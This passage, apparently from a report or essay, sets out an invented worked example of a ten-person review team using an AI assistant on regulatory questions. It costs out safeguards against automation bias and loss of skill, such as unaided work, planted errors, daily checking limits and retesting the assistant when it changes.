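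### An illustration for a ten-person team

This example is invented, and no one has tested the arrangement as a whole. A team of eight experienced reviewers and two novices gets 400 questions a quarter of the same type as the coating move. Without an assistant, each question would take an average of four hours, for a total of 1,600 hours a quarter.

With the assistant, the team sorts the questions into three groups by risk. It spends 45 minutes on each of 200 low-risk questions, two and a half hours on each of 150 standard ones and six hours on each of 50 high-risk ones, for a total of 825 hours and a saving of 775. These times include writing down a first answer and working through the requirement list. A reviewer checks every answer, and high-risk questions also go to a specialist who doesn't see the assistant's answer.

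| Part | Extra hours a quarter | Trigger and action | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer before the assistant's | None | Blank or copied entries in 5% of cases: lock the assistant until the reviewer has written one | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Requirement list | 30 | Any omission not on the list: add it and recheck the past year's similar answers | Reasoning and analogy |
| Full review of 20 low-risk answers | 20 | One serious error: tighten the sorting rule | Simulation in another field |
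| At most three hours of checking a day | None, but some delay | Limit exceeded on three days in a month: postpone questions or add staff | Experiment on time pressure; the number is a guess |
| Specialist decides without seeing the assistant's answer | None | Reviewer and specialist differ on one case in five: retrain on that type of case | Experiment on misleading advice; no trial of the arrangement |
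| 40 questions answered unaided | 80 | Fewer than 30 done: schedule them first next quarter | Analogy with aviation |
| Unaided test twice a year | 30 | Team score falls by 20 points: double the unaided work | No trial of its effect on skill |
| Novices' first six months without the assistant | 96 | Score below the agreed standard: extend the period | Experiments on learning; the length is a guess |
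| 40 planted errors, half of them omissions | 120 | 20 or fewer caught: cut the daily limit and test again | Airport field data, by analogy |

The extra work comes to 376 hours, including two extra hours for each unaided question and three hours to write, check and review each planted error. Each novice spends three hours a week on past cases and gets an hour of feedback.

If the true detection rate stays at 65%, the team will catch 20 or fewer of the 40 planted errors by chance in about 4% of quarters. If the rate has fallen to 55%, this will happen in just under a third of quarters, so the trigger will probably go off within a year. Because the trigger can also go off by chance, it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a decline. Each unaided test has 12 questions per person, or 120 answers in all. By the formula for testing reviewers before and after an assistant arrives, that is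 enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50%, but not a fall of ten points.

Planted errors would make up about 9% of the answers the team reviews, compared with a target of 2.9% at the airport. A small team can't keep planted errors that rare and still plant enough to learn much.

The team also needs to retest the assistant when it changes. In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a blog post for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, Hubmayr suggests that drug companies ask their contractors what happens when the model or its prompts change. This team could rerun 50 questions with known answers after every change to either, and whenever FDA revises the guidance.

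Even with the extra work, the assistant saves about 400 hours a quarter, slightly less than one person works in twelve 35-hour weeks. A manager who looked only at the original saving of 775 hours might cut almost two posts. The remaining staff would have no time for the unaided work, the tests or the planted errors.
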